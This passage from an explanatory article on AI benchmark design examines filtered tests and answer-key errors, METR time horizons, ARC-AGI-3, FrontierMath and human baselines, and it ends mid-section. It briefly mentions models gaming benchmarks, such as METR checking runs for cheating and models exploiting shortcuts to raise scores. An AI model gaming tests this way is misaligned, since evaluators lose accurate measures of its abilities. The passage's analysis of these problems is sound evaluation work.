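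Scores didn't stay near zero for long. GPT-5, which came out after the test, scored 25.3%. The organizers had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the record in mid-February 2026 was only 48.4%, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Tools such as web search make that figure hard to compare with the earliest ones, but the rise is far too large to be rerun noise, so many of the questions must have been only moderately too hard for the models used to filter them.

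### Why wrong answers survive the filter

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer appears to fail, and the filter keeps the question. The filter keeps sound questions only when the model can't answer them, so filtering raises the proportion of faulty ones.

Let e be the share of candidate questions with a wrong key, and q the share of sound questions that the filter model answers correctly. Assume that the model never happens to give the wrong answer listed in a faulty key. The share of wrong keys after filtering is then:

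e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − q))

The table applies this to 1,000 candidate questions, of which 50 (5%) have a wrong key.

| Sound questions the filter model gets right | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Wrong keys as a share of the filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | about 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | about 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | about 51% |

All 50 questions with wrong answer keys remain whichever model is used as the filter, but a stronger model removes more of the sound questions. Filtering with the strongest available model to make the test as hard as possible therefore also produces the highest share of errors. A panel of models has the same effect as a stronger model, because a sound question is removed if any member answers it correctly.

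A model may give the same wrong answer as a faulty key, either because it learned the same mistake as the question writer or by chance, so assuming that models always miss faulty questions is a little too pessimistic. If models match the key on a fifth of the faulty questions, the share of wrong keys in the 80% row falls from about 21% to about 17%.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for Humanity's Last Exam. About 13,000 questions passed the filter from 70,000 attempts, or 19%. If every question with a wrong answer key passed, filtering multiplied the share of wrong keys by a little more than five. Specialists who made errors in 3% of the original attempts could have produced a filtered set with errors in 16% of its questions, and an original error rate of 5% would have become 27%. The estimate is imprecise because the 70,000 attempts include repeats, and the later review should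 have removed some of the errors.

### The audit and the organizers' reply

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human experts and its own software, it found that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers directly conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

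One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key listed oganesson. FutureHouse objected that researchers have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that named a naturally occurring gas would have been marked wrong, which made the question more likely to be included in the test.

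Reviewers had little chance of catching such errors, because they didn't have to verify a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, preprint, 2025). FutureHouse blamed the incentive to stump models, which it thought had encouraged trick questions. That may be part of the explanation, but the arithmetic shows that the filter would also have collected honest mistakes.

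The organizers estimated that the problem was about half that size. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of the questions in full. The students, question writers and organizers then went back and forth over any errors until they agreed. They did this in two rounds of 200 questions each, according to the *Nature* paper. After the first round, the organizers removed or revised questions with similar faults. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

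That estimate covers all subjects, so the organizers ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found disagreement on about 18% of them. The figure rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissented. The counting rule therefore accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points between the organizers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

The organizers gave three reasons for preferring the lower figure. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Some questions come from the writers' own laboratory work, which a literature search may not find. Other questions are multiple-choice and ask only for the most plausible option, but the organizers say outside reviewers wrongly looked for sources supporting that option as the answer to an open-ended question.

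The first point is convincing, since a single hurried reviewer can easily be wrong about a specialist question. The other two are harder to accept as a full defence. The submission rules required unambiguous answers that experts in the field would accept, and an answer only the writer can confirm doesn't clearly meet that standard. The organizers' procedure also let question writers argue for their own answer keys. The true error rate in chemistry and biology probably lies between the two estimates, but even the organizers' figure is high enough to affect how people should read the scores.

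The effect grows as models improve. If 15.4% of the questions are disputed and models always miss them, no model can score above about 85%. A model that scores 74.2% would then be answering about 88% of the undisputed questions correctly, and disputed questions would make up about 60% of its failures. Filtering the test again with that model would leave mostly disputed questions. The 88% and 60% estimates would be lower if models sometimes agree with a disputed key, or if some of those keys are right after all. The organizers expect models to reach a "noise ceiling" and plan a regularly updated version of the test.

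Humanity's Last Exam now has a smaller, cleaned version called HLE-Diamond, which its makers produced with help from research communities, according to Artificial Analysis. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis now uses it in its index, without tools, and warns that the results aren't directly comparable with its earlier ones, which came from 2,158 text-only questions. Removing wrong answer keys should also raise scores by itself. A model that correctly answers 88% of the sound questions would score 74% if 15.4% of the keys were wrong and 88% if none were.

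Finding bad answer keys takes the least work when reviewers check questions thoroughly after filtering. In the example with an 80% filter model, reviewers would check 240 questions instead of 1,000 and still see all 50 errors. Humanity's Last Exam did review questions after filtering, when errors were most concentrated, but the five-minute rule limited how many errors reviewers could catch.

### How to read a low score

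The main complaint about filtered tests is that people take a low score as a measure of a model's general level, when the score depends on which questions the filter removed. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam announced that current models could answer fewer than 10% of the expert questions, and the *Nature* paper presents the low scores as a marked gap between models and human experts. But the same models had been used to filter the questions, and they blocked about four-fifths of experts' attempts to write one they couldn't answer. That figure combines the successes of several models, so it isn't a score for any one of them, but it does show that the models would have looked very different on the questions as experts first wrote them.

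The same method could make human experts look worse than models. If a builder kept only questions that models answered correctly and experts got wrong, the experts would score close to zero. The size of the gap at launch therefore depends largely on how the builder selected the questions. Questions that the builder chose without looking at either group's results would give better evidence of a gap.

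Filtering can also give two equally good models different scores. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 50 of those are the same questions. If the test keeps only the 40 questions the first model misses, the first model scores zero and the second scores 25%, or 10 of the 40. Filtering against the second model reverses the result. Keeping only the 30 questions that both models miss gives both zero, but a third model of the same ability might answer a few of them and look better than either.

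The first rise in scores after a filtered test comes out may overstate progress, because the new models weren't used to filter the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, this effect can't have been large for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the test and scored 7.8%, about the same as o1. DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used as a filter either, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. Comparisons between later models, such as GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, avoid most of this problem because neither was used to choose the questions.

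These results also bear on how far the 2021 findings apply to newer systems. Phang and colleagues used 18 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained each one for the task it was tested on. Humanity's Last Exam repeats two of their findings with much larger models: every model scored low at launch, and experts disputed many of the answers to questions that had passed the filter. The audits covered only those questions, so this isn't a controlled re-test. The exam also can't show whether filtering lowers scores more for models related to a filter model, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models in the panel, and all of their later models are therefore related to one. It doesn't test whether rankings are unstable either, because that would require several versions of the exam with different filter models.

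A gentler filter avoids some of these problems. Artificial Analysis made a harder version of CritPt v2, a set of 70 physics research problems, by removing the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. It kept the other 40, including those that some of the models could solve. All seven models lost the same 30 correct answers, so their order on those runs couldn't change, and the gaps between their percentage scores grew. For example, two models that scored 60% and 70% on the full set would score 30% and 47.5% on the harder one. A model outside the group gains slightly relative to the seven if it would have failed some of the removed problems.

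This filter also raises the share of wrong answer keys less than an ordinary filter does. If 5% of the original keys were wrong and all of those problems stayed, the share would rise to just under 9%, compared with 21% for an ordinary filter whose model answers 80% of sound questions correctly. The resulting test is easier and won't stay useful as long, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for comparing current models.

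## Setting difficulty by what people can do

Questions that a filter model fails today may be easy for next year's models, so the difficulty of a filtered test depends on when it was made. Human ability changes much more slowly, so a builder who bases difficulty on what people can do gets a stable standard and can compare models released years apart on one scale. The builder needs a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks.

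### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of 2 hours and 8 hours make it a 4-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead. It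 then runs each model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β measures how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability, except that each model, rather than each question, has its own slope. Because t is a human time, a new model can't change the difficulty of any task.

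The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour math problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

The time a task takes people only roughly predicts how hard it is for models. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If task length fully determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

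Setting P to 0.8 in the same curve and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 2^(1.39/β). The table shows several success rates for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, assuming a slope of 0.6.

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | about 2.4 hours |
| 95% | about 24 minutes |
| 99% | under 4 minutes |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low and arbitrary standard. He adds that the existing tasks would leave plenty of headroom if METR required 80% or 95%. He has a point about headroom, since an 80% horizon is a few hours and METR has far more tasks of that length. But METR says a 99% standard would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

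Whether 50% is low also depends on how often people succeed. If half of professionals fail a task, a model that completes it half the time succeeds as often as they do. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its average times, so those times don't reflect how often people fail.

### Too few tasks left to fail

In early 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that the newsletter Understanding AI gave as 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound was so high because the model had failed too few tasks to give a tighter estimate. METR's suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen.

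Success on short tasks gives a lower bound on a model's time horizon, but finding an upper bound requires tasks long enough that the model fails. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its 50% horizon would be about 40 hours with a slope of 0.6, or about 18 hours with a slope of 1.2. Telling these cases apart requires tasks of 20 or 40 hours. The upper bound matters most to developers who use time horizons to argue that a model is safe.

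METR had already tried to fix this with a revision, described in January, that raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The upper bound for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Within weeks, the ratio was back up to about five for Opus 4.6, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

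The revision also changed the estimates for existing models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated time for horizons to double, counting models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the different mix of tasks and to random noise. Even when difficulty is measured by how long tasks take people, the results still depend on which tasks are chosen.

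### The cost of timing people

Collecting two human baselines for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. That is 80 weeks for one full-time person, and at $300 an hour it would cost $960,000. Failed attempts add to the total, because only successful ones are used to estimate how long a task takes.

Two baselines also give only a rough estimate of a task's length. If individual times typically differ from the true length by a factor of two, the geometric mean of two times is still typically off by a factor of about 1.6. A 32-hour task could easily be estimated at 20 or 52 hours.

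Timing people on tasks at the frontier costs more as models improve, because the tasks get longer. If horizons double every 131 days, the cost of timing the same number of these tasks rises about sevenfold each year. The timing also takes longer. Somebody has to work on a two-month task for two months, and in that time the horizon would grow by more than a third.

Asking experts how long a task would take is much cheaper than timing people on it. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26, so its scale rested mainly on expert judgment at the lengths that matter most for the best models. This resembles the Angoff method, in which judges predict how a borderline candidate would do. Both methods depend on how accurate the judges' predictions are.

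By November 2026, METR was also relying on its researchers' judgment to grade some tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar was presumably lower than usefulness. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and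 did worse than people.

People still set the standard on such tasks, but it is based on their opinion of the work rather than the time it takes. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

Even an accurately timed task may be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's human sample is small and biased and that its tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score every task, none involves working with other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR itself listed these differences from ordinary work. It also says that its times probably overstate how long the work would take an expert, because its contractors, like new hires, lack the background that an established employee would have.

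OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents succeeded at tasks from the company's own research work. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results differed greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

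Drawing METR's curve through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Eight months earlier, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the working times at OpenAI are estimates. If those estimates assume researchers who already know the code, that may explain part of the gap.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from the OpenAI data and similar data from Google that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He also says the gap is growing, citing the slow rise of OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. The level of ability does look much lower than those forecasts suggest, but the rate of growth is less clear. The same rough calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, which would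 mean a doubling every five months or so. That isn't far from the pace on METR's own tasks, though the March figure requires extending the curve to tasks shorter than any in the data.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, compares models with members of the public rather than professionals. Its 135 turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

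The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Ten people try each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the human baseline. The foundation leaves out the best player in case that result was a fluke. A model's score on a completed level is then:

score = min(1, human actions / AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and a model that needs 100 gets 1%. Using fewer than 10 earns no bonus. Later levels carry more weight. Only actions that change the game are counted, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score. The foundation also planned to cut models off at five times the human count. If that limit applies to actions, the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%, and the model that needs 100 actions would be cut off before finishing.

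When the test came out in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Grok-4.20 scored zero. These scores are hard to interpret because the scoring rule combines how many levels a model completes with how efficiently it completes them. If we ignore the extra weight on later levels, a model could score 0.37% by completing one level in 270 as efficiently as the baseline player, or by completing about 9% of levels with five times as many actions as that player.

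The rule is also harder on models than the phrase "human baseline" suggests. If the median player needs twice as many actions as the second-best, the median player would score 25% on that level. The claim that people can solve every game is also about a group. If each player had a 30% chance of solving a game, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of ten players solved it. The foundation squares the ratio to make brute force nearly worthless, so that a high score requires understanding the game. That aim is reasonable, but comparing 100% for people with less than 1% for models overstated how far the models were behind one ordinary person.

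Critics also objected to the ban on task-specific software. The official leaderboard tests every model with the same basic prompt and without a custom harness, which is software that feeds the game to the model and helps it plan. The critics argued that the low scores partly reflected missing tools. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, replied that general intelligence means handling a new task without help designed for it, as ordinary people do in these games. Some evidence from the foundation's tests with Duke University supports him. Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports.

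By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second version also cost less to run. The standard version lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Neither feature contains anything about the games, so Chollet's argument against task-specific help doesn't apply to them. ARC Prize now reports both results. It defends the standard version as an equal comparison between companies' models and says that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

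ARC Prize lists other custom software on a separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where submissions must be general-purpose and entrants report most scores themselves.

The best models have since scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November 2026. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches its result with OpenAI's memory features, so the leading scores probably come from that setup. The test still separates weaker models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 scoring 72.44% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82%.

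Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to saturation in about eight months, although its difficulty was tied to people throughout. One reason is that the score is capped, so a model that needs half as many actions as the baseline player gets the same 100% as one that matches that player. In a separate comparison with the median player who completed each level, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

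### Humanity's First Exam

An easy test can still separate strong models if its pass mark requires consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, has 544 questions that most people should find simple, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

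The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. A much stricter measure, called family pass⁴, counts a family as passed only if the model answers all four variants correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Repetition alone can make the test this demanding. If a model answers correctly with probability p each time and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 answers in a family right with probability p¹⁶. At p = 0.97, it would pass 61% of families. To pass 99%, it would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time. The leading models did much better than 61% because their errors cluster on certain questions, so more families have no errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models tested.

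The strict measure also shows differences between models that the easy questions hide. The 12 models the researchers highlighted scored between 98.5% and 100% when they only had to succeed once in repeated attempts, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when every answer had to be right. A builder can therefore make a saturated test useful again without writing harder questions, if the test is meant to measure reliability.

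Kelly and colleagues chose the exam's questions based partly on model errors, not just on what people find easy. They kept an original question only if at least one of five current models got it wrong at least once in four attempts each. This model-based filter is mild, since a question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time still has a 46% chance of producing an error in the 20 attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. As with other filtered tests, the scores can't show how often models fail at such tasks in general.

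### Which people, and under what conditions

These tests compare models with different groups of people. METR's professionals mostly attended leading universities, while ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public regardless of their experience with puzzles. Both choices are reasonable, but "human level" means something different in each case. A buyer who wants to replace a specialist needs a baseline from specialists, because the public's average score would set the pass mark too low.

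People and models also work under different conditions. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers comparing people with machines had often treated a difference in performance as a difference in competence. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it shows under particular conditions. A child, for example, may understand a question but lack the words to answer it. Firestone recommended giving both sides similar constraints, or adapting the task so that each side can show what it knows.

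Firestone's main examples came from image recognition. Some programs confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. The mistake looks inhuman, but the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can call the picture a pattern. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou made people choose between labels too, the participants often picked the same one as the program.

Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind found a similar problem with language models in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024). Earlier researchers had reported that models were worse than people at sentences with one clause nested inside another, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, much less than the training people had received, and the models did better than the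 people had. They also handled sentences with deeper nesting than the people had tried. He then reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

The two GPT-6 Astra scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit this pattern. A model that loses its reasoning between requests can't remember what it was thinking one move ago, as a person would. Much of the shortfall at 62.7% was therefore a matter of performance rather than competence. This explanation works less well for Opus 4.6, which still scored zero on an unfamiliar game after researchers had given it extra software. Competence is a useful idea only if someone can test for it by removing a constraint and seeing whether the score recovers, because otherwise it can excuse any failure.

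Giving a model extra help can also bias the comparison in its favor. In another experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs while it played, and the model built maze solvers and search tools. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together. This combined result may be more useful to a buyer, since people can usually use computers at work.

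### Human error as a pass mark

If a model is going to replace people at a task, the people's error rate is a natural pass mark. Suppose clerks process 95% of invoices correctly and a model processes 97% correctly. Switching to the model would reduce errors, but a pass mark of 99% would prevent the switch.

This reasoning assumes that the errors are equally harmful and equally easy to catch. Failures like those in Humanity's First Exam may be harder to catch, because a supervisor wouldn't think to check whether a system that writes good software can count mugs. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If two people each miss 5% of the faults in a document and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of the faults will get past both of them, but nearly 5% might get past two copies of the same model.

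A human error rate can also be too lenient, because machines don't have the same limits as people. An accountant who makes one slip per thousand sums is doing well, but a calculator that did so would be useless. People can fail a strict consistency test too. Someone who answers each easy question correctly 98% of the time, with independent slips, would get 16 in a row right only 72% of the time. The leading models average 85.8% on Humanity's First Exam, but exceeding 72% doesn't make them good enough for an automated process that nobody checks.

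## Building tests far ahead of current models or replacing them often

Models took only about eight months to saturate ARC-AGI-3. A builder who expects similar progress can either write questions so far beyond current models that they will take years to catch up, or write questions that suit current models and replace them as they become too easy.

### Starting near zero

The best-known advice on building tests far ahead of current models comes from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench. In a blog post quoted in Chen's *State of Benchmarks*, Press tells builders to think of benchmarks that would have systems "achieving -200% at launch", meaning the questions are so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better. El Filali and Bedar (2026) draw on the same post in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* and recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%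 for frontier models. They consider a benchmark dead if the top model already scores 80% at release.

The advice makes sense only as a statement about distance, because a score can't be negative and three times zero is still zero. Logits, the natural logarithms of the odds of success, can express that distance. A 50% chance of success is 0 logits, 5% is −2.9 and 0.1% is −6.9. In the item response formula with a discrimination of 1, a model that gains one unit of ability gains one logit on every question.

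The table shows how long the test would last if all the questions were equally hard and the best models gained two logits a year.

| Best score at launch | Years until the best score is 5% | Years until the best score is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | already above | 0.8 |
| 50% | already above | 1.5 |
| 10% | already above | 2.6 |
| 5% | 0 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Starting a test at 0.1% instead of 5% makes it last two years longer, but the added years come at the start, when results provide very little information. On 100 questions, a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each one correctly gets them all wrong nine times in ten. After six more months of progress, a model has a 0.27% chance on each and still gets them all wrong about three times in four.

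A low starting score also makes steady progress look sudden. The best score in this example would be 0.1% at launch, then 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and 96% over the next five years. Ability rises by the same amount every year, but most of the rise in the score happens in the third and fourth years.

Builders can't predict how long a test will last from its starting score alone, because real tests mix easy and hard questions. If the best model scores 5% on a 100-question test and every question is equally hard, two years of progress take the score to 74%. If the model instead passes ten of the questions half the time and the other 90 are seven logits beyond it, it still starts at 5%, but the same progress takes it only to 14%.

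A score of exactly zero is even less informative about how far models are from succeeding. ProgramBench, which asks models to produce whole programs, launched with every frontier model at 0%. About a week later a GPT model had scored above zero, as ProgramBench's creator John Yang discussed in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks*. Near-zero scores can also be evidence against memorization. ProgramBench and SWE-bench use public code, and critics say that models may have seen the answers in training. Press (2026) replied that models would not start near 0% if they had memorized the answers. That is a good argument for the models tested at launch, but not for later ones, which may have trained on published solutions.

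In late 2026, builders could still make a test on which models initially scored low. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, a benchmark of work in areas such as chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%. They worked with 14 specialist data companies, because it takes expertise to write tasks that current models rarely solve and that are hard for the right reasons. Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks, so those parts of the test can't rank the models for now.

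### Low scores for the wrong reasons

Some tests are hard only because their scoring is faulty. In an example from a conference talk that AI Engineer reported, a task asked for a phone number without specifying the format, and the grader accepted only one. Claude Haiku and the much stronger Fable both scored 20%. Fable found the right number 80% of the time but usually wrote it in another format. A test builder looking only for low scores would have kept this task, and scores on it could later jump just because a new model happened to use the accepted format.

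The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, argues that builders shouldn't try to minimize models' scores at launch. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers look for the easiest way to raise the score, which may have little to do with the ability in the benchmark's name. For example, models could answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images, without seeing the images. The blogger recommends that builders look for shortcuts in their own tests before release, by training small models on similar questions or asking a coding agent to find them. If scores stay low after that, the difficulty is more likely to come from the ability the test is meant to measure.

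This is compatible with starting near zero, and shash42 notes that Press's post also warned about shortcuts. But it means a builder should measure how much better instructions raise a model's score. If a few extra lines of instructions would take a model from 5% to 60%, the test will last as long as one that starts at 60%.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, shows how long a test built far ahead of current models can last. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its original problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, which a computer can then grade. The main set covers Tiers 1 to 3. Tier 4 is a smaller set of exceptionally difficult problems, some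 of which would take a researcher days.

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, no model scored above 2%. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached 29% on the main set and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% on Tier 4, a small set on which that score means missing about one problem. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page comparing that model with others, lists a top Tier 4 score of 100%.

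Scores on the main set therefore rose from almost nothing to nearly 90% in 19 months, and scores on Tier 4 rose even faster. On the current version of Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored 20%, and Fable 5 scored 88% eight months later. That is a gain of 3.4 logits, or about five a year, and at that rate a test that starts at 5% reaches 95% in 14 months. The earlier table's rate of two logits a year would have been far too low for mathematics. The Tier 4 estimate is rough, because the tier has only 43 problems and they are not equally hard.

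Repeated runs on the main set show that its problems varied widely in difficulty. In 2025 GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. If every problem had been equally hard and the runs independent, a second run would have raised the share solved at least once to 50%, and 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. Instead, GPT-5 solved 35% after two runs and 46% after 32, because it could solve some problems almost every time and others almost never. Together, all the models Epoch had tested had solved 57% of the problems.

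Epoch audited the benchmark and found errors in 42% of its problems, so some of the unsolved ones were probably faulty. The second version, released in June 2026, corrected 135 problems and dropped 12 more. The corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Errors can go unnoticed for a long time in a benchmark where scores start near zero, because people have little reason to suspect the answer key when models fail 98% of the problems.

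FrontierMath also had a possible conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded it and has access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems in the first version of Tier 4, along with their solutions. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 5 of the 20 problems the company had not seen and 3 of the 28 it had seen. There is no sign in these results that access raised the score, though the numbers are small.

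### Problems that nobody has solved

A builder can go further and use problems that human experts have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes one such set of math problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. A computer can check a proposed solution to each problem. For instance, if a problem asks for an object with certain properties, a program can test whether a proposed object has them.

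Contributors write the checking program for their own problem, and Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, reviews all the problems. In the Epoch AI podcast interview *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham says the hard part is coming up with a problem. It has to be unsolved, interesting to mathematicians and possible to check automatically, and few problems meet all three conditions.

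A solution to an open problem is very strong evidence of ability, because the model can't have copied the answer. Failure is much harder to interpret. The problem may need methods that no one has invented, or the object to be found may not exist. Epoch accepts that a percentage score may not suit these problems and treats each one as a case study.

Each problem is also useful as a test only once. After someone publishes a solution, later models can find it online or learn it in training, so a later model that solves the problem may be no better than an earlier one that failed. Builders can't use the same problem to compare models across years, though they can do so with a private set of questions.

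First Proof, a set of ten research questions that a group of mathematicians released in February 2026, avoids one of these difficulties. They knew every question had a solution because they had already proved the answers, which they had not yet published. But most proofs need an expert to grade them, and these questions also lose their value once the answers are public.

Models are no longer certain to score zero on tests built from open problems. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra has already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. These problems are therefore more useful as tests, since some models can now succeed, but builders will also use them up faster.

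Optimization tasks are another way to test beyond human ability. Their results are graded as better or worse, with no correct answer to cap the score, so a model can keep improving after it passes the best human. PostTrainBench, for example, gives an AI agent ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. Such a test may never saturate, but it can still measure the wrong thing. As shash42 points out, the two leading agents mostly trained the small model on reasoning from stronger models. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy from, so the scores are weaker evidence about whether AI could improve itself than they appear to be.

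### Replacing the questions

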